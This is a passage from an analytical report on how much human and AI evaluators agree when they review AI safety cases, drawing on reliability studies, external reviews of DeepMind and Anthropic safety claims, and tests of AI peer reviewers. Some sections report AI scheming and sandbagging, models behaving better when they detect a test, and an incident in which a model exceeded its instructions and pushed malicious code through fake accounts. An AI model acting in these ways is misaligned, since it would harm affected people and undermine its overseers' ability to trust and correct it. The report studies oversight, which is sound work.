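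These teams did their own analyses, whereas deployment panels usually assess a case that someone else has written. Another European exercise was closer to a deployment panel's work, because experts from nine countries reviewed an existing risk analysis of a chemical plant. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the exercise's design but doesn't report how much the experts agreed.

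### What seems to bring teams closer together

A few exercises from the nuclear industry give some idea of what helps safety panels, although no study has varied one feature of a panel at a time. In a European benchmark in the 1980s, 15 teams estimated how likely staff at a German nuclear plant were to make mistakes. Boring and colleagues describe how the organisers narrowed the task in stages for routine test procedures. At first each team used its own approach, and they divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then told everyone which mistakes to analyse and which two methods to use, but the estimates were still far apart. Finally, the organisers specified everything except the last calculation. The estimates moved closer together, but considerable differences remained, partly because teams using the same method took their figures from different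 tables.

Fixed criteria therefore seem to help, but only if they come with instructions for applying them. The wording of the question also matters. In Greenberg's study, about 4% of members reported difficulty when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, compared with about 9% when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. One member thought the drug should be approved but was unsure how to answer the question about risks. These answers suggest that a panel needs a direct question, although difficulty isn't the same as disagreement.

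Numerical endpoints seem to help when someone can measure them. In a clinical trial, researchers can count how many patients survived. Nobody had millions of years of accident data for the ammonia plant, so the teams' precise figures rested on assumptions that varied from team to team. A numerical limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe would have the same weakness. A limit on how often a monitor misses planted attacks would be easier to apply consistently, though it would cover only part of the risk.

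More time doesn't guarantee agreement. The ammonia project lasted three years, although the teams didn't work on it continuously. In the European nuclear benchmark, the most detailed analyses tended to miss the most important mistakes.

Access and experience may do more to make predictions reliable. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, compared nine teams' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator at an American nuclear plant. The teams had visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed training staff. Teams that used the same method mostly came within a factor of about ten of each other, and most ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. These results were better than those of an earlier international study, which had not included such visits. But some of the analysts had taken part in that study and most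 knew its results, so they may have learned from it. They also knew more about how American crews work.

Even then, many teams underestimated how hard the most difficult task was, and all four crews failed it. Agreement between the teams would not have revealed that error, which the organisers discovered because they could watch the crews.

Feedback of this kind is possible even when real accidents are rare. In a study by Barry Kirwan that Boring and colleagues describe, 30 analysts estimated error rates for 30 tasks, nearly all of which researchers had observed in plants or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, but the analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy. The tasks were fairly routine, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar emergencies. Before relying on evaluators' judgment about a real model, developers could give them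 similar practice with safety cases that contain known flaws and see which evaluators notice the flaws.

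## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

Researchers have studied the people who judge AI systems much less than they have studied peer reviewers, drug committees or engineers. One recent study measured how closely experts agree when they rate a model's answers for safety. Outside teams have also reviewed a few complete safety cases. Their reports show what evaluators notice and what developers let them see, but not how often a second team would reach the same verdict.

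### Three psychiatrists rating 360 AI responses

Many people ask chatbots for help with mental health problems, and developers may rely on a handful of specialists to judge whether the answers are safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much such specialists agree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, some describing their symptoms openly and others only hinting at them, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The replies covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD.

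Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice examples. "Boundaries" in the table means how clearly a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do:

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
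|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundaries | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| All factors pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable reliability. Ratings of how likely and how severe the harm would be, the two factors closest to a deployment panel's question, were among the least reliable. Range restriction may explain part of this, since few of the replies may have been really dangerous. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm factors, which left little room for differences between replies.

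The psychiatrists also barely distinguished the severity of harm from its likelihood, and their ratings of the two correlated at 0.91. A panel that asks its members for both may get two ratings of the same general impression.

Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance between each of a reply's three ratings and their mean. It was 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022) but small on a five-point scale. Still, one might hope for the opposite result, because clinicians have clearer safety rules for suicide than for ADHD.

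### Disagreement that averaging does not remove

Much of the disagreement could be predicted from who was rating. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1.

In interviews after the ratings, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high score for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any replies did, and Rater C gave 92% of all replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make the person close the chat.

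This matters more for a release decision than the low ICCs do. Suppose a developer required an average boundaries score of at least 3. Over 360 replies, random disagreements about individual replies would mostly cancel out, but the difference in standards would remain. A would pass these replies as a group and C would fail them, however many more replies they read.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help. Longer discussions might make the experts conform to one another, as seems to have happened on the mock NIH panels, and settling the dispute would force one of them to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. But a written rule could have removed most of the disagreement about boundaries. It could either require reminders to users that they are talking to an AI or not require them, and all three psychiatrists could have applied either version without changing their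 philosophies. The rule would not have shown which standard protects patients better, and somebody would still have had to choose one, preferably before the ratings began.

Some of the evidence for consistent outlooks is also weaker than it looks. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, but this is little evidence of direct opposition, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies. The researchers also interpret C's high scores on the harm factors to mean that C saw more danger than the others did, but elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw less.

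The study had only three raters, whom the researchers chose to differ in specialty and theoretical orientation. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each one's ratings were over time. The results show that well-qualified experts can disagree this much after preparing together, but not that most panels would. A developer also can't assume that agreement measured on one model will hold for the next, because when rating boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed more about GPT-5's replies than about any other model's.

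### How often AI evaluations report agreement

Many researchers who evaluate AI don't publish figures like these. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers about evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In 26 of them (47%), the researchers reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Caban deliberately included examples of good and bad practice, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field.

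Caban and three language models each classified the papers. The four agreed well on whether a paper included such a measure (alpha of 0.83), but less on whether the measure suited the paper's design. Depending on the classifier, between 61% and 84% of the papers had a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure.

Some of the papers may not have needed to measure agreement between raters, because many benchmarks score results by a fixed rule. But a fixed rule can still give wrong scores. Caban cites tests in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

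Caban proposes that any scoring used to decide a deployment should have an alpha of at least 0.80. The psychiatrists' pooled alpha was 0.15. Even the members of the mock NIH panels reached only 0.67 after discussion. A developer that adopted Caban's threshold would therefore need to ask reviewers a much more precise question than "is this safe enough?", or use automatic scoring and check separately that it measured the right thing.

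### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

An evaluator of a whole safety case has to judge an argument as well as a model's answers. The most detailed public account of outsiders doing so is Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published the safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind's argument was roughly this:

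1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show both abilities.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months. After some background reading, each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked what the case covered and whether its logic held. Two members each examined one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The team listed ways the model could cause harm and worked out four in detail. It also tested DeepMind's evidence against published research and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

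The reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also left unclear whether the claim applied to the model alone or to the model with tools and long-term memory.

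The reviewers' main objection to the first step was that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying faulty code. Ordinary checks had let both changes through. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a model could get such a change through on purpose, but they weaken the claim that it would need exceptional stealth.

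On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. In their counter-cases, the reviewers added that AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and that test results are insufficient without evidence about how the company builds and oversees its systems.

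These are serious concerns, but their number is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. The reviewers set out to show that it was not safe to deploy, which helps to find faults but not to judge how serious they are. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though DeepMind may never have intended it to support one. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review included no exchange in which it could answer each point with unpublished evidence. The paper's favourable view of the review method is not independent, because Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the method.

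### What the team noticed early and later dropped

On first reading, the team's six members had already listed, between them, a surprising number of the problems they later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted more of them immediately. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a clear correlation but give no figures, and with six people it could easily reflect one or two strong reviewers. The correlation fits the finding that journal reviewers whom editors rated highly found more flaws, and it suggests that a developer should look for experienced reviewers before adding more people.

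At the end, the team compared its findings with the initial lists and found four significant doubts that nobody had developed:

- DeepMind had asked whether the model was able to scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.
- It had treated the ability as all or nothing, although a model might be partly capable.
- A model wouldn't need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
- The case mixed an argument that the model was unable to cause harm with an argument that people would stop it.

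The doubt about monitoring would have strengthened the team's main objection to DeepMind's first step. The team was careful but still lost track of the doubt during three months' work, which suggests that a deployment panel should keep every initial doubt on a list until somebody has answered it or explained why it doesn't matter. Similarly, NeurIPS area chairs' decision notes rarely mentioned points that only one reviewer had raised.

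The paper doesn't report how many of the six raised each doubt. Readers could have used those counts to estimate how many problems all six missed, in the same way as for the NeurIPS reviews.

A review on this scale may also be too slow for a real release. This one took three months and came out nearly a year after the safety case. The reviewers said that if they had worked more closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost immediately, and asked for the missing information. That would have been faster, but nobody would have examined the rest of the argument.

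### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Unlike the team that examined DeepMind's case, METR had the developer's cooperation and access to unpublished material.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's interests and contribute to a disaster. The reviewers had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. They broadly agreed that the risk was low. Among other reservations, they thought that the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour.

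Two months later METR (2026) was more critical. It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the same model posed very little risk of automating research and development. In an updated version of the review, METR (2026) doubted the survey evidence because its own research had found that answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, which the argument had overlooked. METR's willingness to disagree makes its agreement in March more informative.

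Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), covered its models as of July 2026. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim about hidden misalignment, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Two evaluators could accept all four and still disagree about whether they add up to "very unlikely", because they could attach different probabilities to the words or disagree about how far the arguments rest on the same evidence.

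In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

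METR and Anthropic both concluded that the risk was low, but METR's main reason would not hold for a more capable model, whereas Anthropic could still point to its safeguards and training. Two deployment panels could similarly give the same verdict on one model and disagree about its successor, so anyone measuring their agreement should compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

METR's October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not check the underlying evidence. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful team with only the public report might well have been more favourable. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did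 not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore judge a model's risk to be low and still find that it may have crossed a threshold, which matters if crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards.

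Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons in this case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access might therefore have interpreted it differently, and readers can't judge how likely that is.

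Reviewers with good access to a model may still be unable to reach a firm conclusion before its release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it didn't have enough difficult tasks. It relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

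### Several judges, but no independent second panel

In every METR review of a risk report, the reviewers read Anthropic's arguments and conclusion before reaching their own. They may have corrected Anthropic's errors, but they may also have accepted its framing, much as a panel member follows the first speaker. Agreement between a developer and its reviewer therefore can't replace agreement between two independent panels.

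The closest thing to a second panel was the review of an earlier Anthropic report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR each reviewed the argument, but METR had seen a draft of the internal review before it finished its own, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later examined four developers, which helps readers compare them but gives only one organisation's judgment of each.

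In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own analysis of the incident alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. If the models realised they were being tested, their good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how they will behave in use. But neither organisation was deciding whether to release a model, and one incident isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers agree.

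For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven named experts graded nine AI companies' safety practices using the same evidence. The institute published only the averages and kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

The averages can roughly illustrate why the individual grades matter. They range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral on a scale where 4 is an A, and their variance is about 0.71. Suppose the seven experts' errors were independent, with a standard deviation of one letter grade. The error variance of each average would be 1/7, or about 0.14, leaving 0.57 for real differences between companies. The ICC would be 0.57 / 0.71 = 0.80 for the average of seven experts, but only 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.36 for one expert.

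Most of that reliability would come from the large gap between the best and worst companies. The top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, a variance of only 0.11, which is less than the assumed error variance. Selecting the top three by the same scores exaggerates the problem, as it did with grant applications, but the order of the leading companies could still be largely due to chance. The institute could settle the question by publishing each expert's grades under an anonymous label such as "Expert 1".

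None of these reviews had two independent panels judge the same deployment without seeing each other's work.

### How to test two panels on the same deployment

A duplicate-panel test would follow the NeurIPS design. An organisation other than the developer would recruit qualified evaluators and divide them at random between two panels, making sure that both had the necessary expertise. The panels would get the same version of the safety case, the same access to the model and the same amount of time. They would not communicate with each other or read earlier reviews.

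Each evaluator would write down a verdict, the reasons for it and a list of faults before discussing the case. The organisers could then compare these notes with each panel's final verdict to see whether discussion had made the two panels more alike. They could also count the faults both panels listed and use that overlap to estimate how many both had missed.

The evaluators should say separately how large they think the risk is and whether a risk of that size is acceptable. If their answers differ, the organisers could then tell whether the evaluators disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

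The panels should also be able to ask for new tests, as a real deployment panel can. At first, each panel would receive only the results it had asked for. After both had given a verdict, the organisers could share all the results with both panels and ask them to judge the case again. If most disagreements then disappeared, they would have arisen because the panels asked for different evidence.

To measure validity as well as reliability, the organisers should plant serious flaws in some of the cases. Suppose 10 of 20 cases are flawed, and each panel wrongly approves four of them. If the panels' mistakes were independent, we would expect both to approve about 1.6 of the same flawed cases (10 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they approved the same four, they would agree perfectly on the flawed cases, and the second panel would catch nothing that the first missed. The remaining cases should include harmless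 changes, so that evaluators can't spot the flawed ones by signs of editing.

The main difficulty is getting enough cases. If the panels split on 4 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the split rate would run from about 8% to 42%. The DeepMind case took four person-months to review, and at that rate reviewing 20 cases twice would take 160 person-months. There may also be too few independent experts, and each additional person with access to confidential evidence increases the risk of a leak.

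Organisers could reduce the cost by having panels judge single claims instead of whole safety cases. Anthropic's section on misalignment would provide eight such claims, although verdicts on claims from the same report would not be fully independent. Organisers could also use older models, whose details are less sensitive. They could change panel members from case to case, because one unusually strict evaluator might otherwise determine most of the results.

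Evaluators may be less careful if they know that a test has no consequences, as critics of the 1981 grant study pointed out. The organisers could therefore include a few current models and commit in advance to giving both panels' verdicts to whoever decides on their release. If the panels disagreed on even one of these models, the developer would learn that its evidence had not settled the question. It would learn much less if they agreed, because two panels that were right only by luck would often agree too.

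## AI reviewers as panel members

A panel short of human experts could add AI reviewers, which write a report within minutes. They might find faults that people miss or apply a standard more consistently, but they might also just repeat an opinion the panel has already heard. Researchers tested all three possibilities in 2026, but mostly with models that were no longer the newest by December, so these figures will go out of date sooner than those for human reviewers.

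### Criticisms that scientists checked

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers. The rest came from three AI reviewers, which could also read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether its evidence was sufficient. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper:

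| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant (p = 0.009). The comparison may favor all three models, because they could list at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained about nine. Longer lists can include more minor requests, which lower the average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's 49% of the time, and the other two models' about 31% of the time.

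About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. This is good evidence that AI can add to a panel's list of concerns. But it can't supply the whole list, because the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points.

The scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field accepts as normal. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that physicists at CERN keep within the collaboration. This gap may matter less for AI safety cases, which have few settled conventions. Another common mistake was reporting that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the authors had described their correction. A panel can catch such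 mistakes by checking the document, but it has to set aside time for this.

### Planted errors and false alarms

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or the general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI systems reviewed both the altered and unaltered versions of the papers.

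The table gives results for three models, each with a one-sentence request and with detailed instructions, and for two systems that can use other tools. Claude Code is a coding agent that can write and run programs. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines models from three developers with separate checks of mathematics, numbers and citations. The false-alarm rate is the share of a system's complaints about the clean copies that were clearly wrong:

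| System | Errors found, astrophysics | False alarms, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
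| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61% | 4% | 73% | 7% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

Given the same one-sentence request, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Two small models that the table omits, both trained specifically on paper reviews, found less than 3% of the errors. A developer who reports only that "an AI system reviewed the safety case" therefore tells readers very little about how thorough the review was.

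The type of error mattered too. Within the "general" category, the systems found typos and repeated words in the machine learning papers 71% of the time, but found larger problems, such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results, only 45% of the time. A serious flaw in a safety case is more likely to resemble the mismatch. For example, a company might test one version of a safeguard and deploy another.

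In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the wrong citations, and no other system found more than 29%. Skepthical has to read the cited paper whenever it checks a citation. Claude Code had access to the papers but never opened one. When Skepthical missed a wrong citation or number, it was mostly because it had never selected that statement for checking. A panel should therefore require its AI reviewer to open the evidence behind each claim it checks and to list the claims it did not check.

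A second AI system can catch errors that the first misses if it works differently. In astrophysics, the correlation between the errors found by Skepthical and Claude Code was only 0.27, and it was close to zero for errors in numbers and citations. These figures imply that the two together found about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 89%.

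No human reviewers took this test, so it can't show whether the AI systems did better than people. The planted errors also had definite locations in the text, so the benchmark did not test whether a system notices that a study is too weak to support its conclusion. The main question about a safety case is often whether the evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion.

### Agreement with human scores

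AI reviewers look less useful when they give scores. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models score 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for leading conferences on language processing. Human reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26. Averaged over five prompts, the models' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.17 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 0.28 (Qwen3.6-35B), with GPT-5.4 at 0.25.

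On this measure, several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with whichever human score was closest to it, which overstates the models' agreement with people. The most accurate combination of model and prompt was off by an average of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, only slightly better than the 0.68 that would result from giving every paper a 2.5 without reading it.

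The scores were not very consistent either. Four of the models scored each paper three times with the same prompt. The three scores were not identical for 41% of papers, and they differed by more than half a point for 22%. A panel can reduce this noise by averaging repeated runs, but averaging does not remove the effect of the prompt, which changed the models' accuracy much more than rerunning did. No prompt was best for every model.

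In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), six mid-sized open models, including Gemma 3 27b and DeepSeek-R1, scored 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Their scores correlated at 0.22 with the experts' average scores. Two human panels' scores correlated at 0.62 on the 26 applications that both had scored, close to the figure for small groups of reviewers in earlier studies. The sample is small and old, and larger models might do better.

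The models did about as well with only an application's title and summary as with the full text, which is the more worrying result for a deployment panel. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores pattern-based guesses rather than evaluations. A panel could check for the same problem by giving its AI reviewer a safety case with the evidence removed. If the score hardly changes, the reviewer was not relying on the evidence.

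### Reviews that resemble each other

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were (1 would mean identical). Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when humans wrote them and 0.882 when AI did.

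AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews, partly because the models reused stock questions. The average similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Claude used the same phrase, asking how the method handles something, in its reviews of 22% of papers. The gap in similarity between human and AI reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions. Stock questions could still be the cause, because they appear in those parts of a review.

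The effect was smaller in real use. Among all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, average similarity across papers was 0.486 for reviews that a detection tool classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

To avoid the problem of shared wording, Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms themselves. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of the pairs from two humans. This sixfold or sevenfold gap overstates the difference because the AI reviews were half as long, which left fewer pairs that could fail to match. After adjusting for length, an AI reviewer's criticism had roughly three times as many matches in another AI review as a human's criticism had in another human review.

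More agreement isn't necessarily bad. AI reviewers might agree because they recognise good work more reliably than people do. The published correlations allow a rough test. Suppose human and AI reviewers all respond to the same quality, and the rest of each score is independent error. Then:

AI–human correlation = √(AI–AI correlation × human–human correlation)

| Study | AI–AI | Human–human | AI–human, expected | AI–human, actual |
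|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baumann and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Sandström and Thelwall | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

(The human figure in the first row comes from Hatzel and colleagues' account of the study, and the one in the second row compares panels.)

In both studies, AI and human scores agreed less than they would if both measured a single shared quality. For the Swedish applications, people plausibly responded to something the AI reviewers missed, since the experts may have known the applicants' reputations. At ICLR, it seems more likely that the AI reviewers responded to something people ignored, because they agreed with each other far more than the humans did. That agreement could reflect a real insight or just a shared preference for a certain style of writing.

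### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Using models from different developers may not give a panel independent opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by having each choose the better of two answers to a question. On 400 general questions, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent.

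On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, slightly worse than asking one of the models at random.

Suppose one safety case in ten has a serious flaw, and each of several AI reviewers misses 30% of such flaws but never raises a false alarm. If one AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, the chance that the case is flawed falls from 10% to 3.2%. If three AI reviewers with independent errors find nothing wrong, it falls to 0.3%.

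Now suppose that all three AI reviewers are unable to detect a fifth of the flaws, the same fifth for each, and that each reviewer independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, and their errors correlate at 0.58, about as strongly as Hossain's team measured. If all three find nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw is still 2.2%. A hundred such reviewers would barely lower that chance, because they would all miss the same fifth of the flaws.

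Older and larger comparisons had similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different developers, and that more accurate models agreed on them more often than less accurate ones. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

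These studies may overstate the problem, because when an answer key is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake. At 92% accuracy, a few bad labels could account for much of the correlation. This is a particular concern for the safety dataset, where people may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, which is also debatable for ambiguous sentences. But bad labels can't easily explain why, in Kohli's study, about half of the mistakes on questions that all nine models got wrong came from reporting a contradiction where there was none, which suggests a shared tendency.

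Forecasting studies need similar caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from separate research, and a surprising event makes all well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction.

AI reviewers' confidence may not help a panel spot their shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they chose the same wrong answer, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

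Mixing models of different strength may be a better way to get independent errors. In Hossain's study, the leading models' errors correlated with those of small open models at only 0.07. But a majority vote of 11 mixed models was right on 91.5% of the general questions, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. On the safety questions, the mixed group did better, at 71% against 68%.

### Rewriting a text to raise its score

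Authors can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving their research. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite the 60 papers, at about 25 cents each, with no new experiments. Scores from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, though some of the rewritten papers contained interpretations that the results did not support.

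Hatzel's team suspected that the original instructions had allowed more than cosmetic changes, so they tested stricter ones. After ten rounds of superficial editing, scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. When they rescored unedited papers the same number of times, 27% rose and 28% fell, so the edits had a real but small effect (0.2 standard deviations). A prompt modelled on Baumann's, but without the parts that could lead to substantive changes, had no significant effect. Permission to invent evidence did not raise scores more than superficial editing did.

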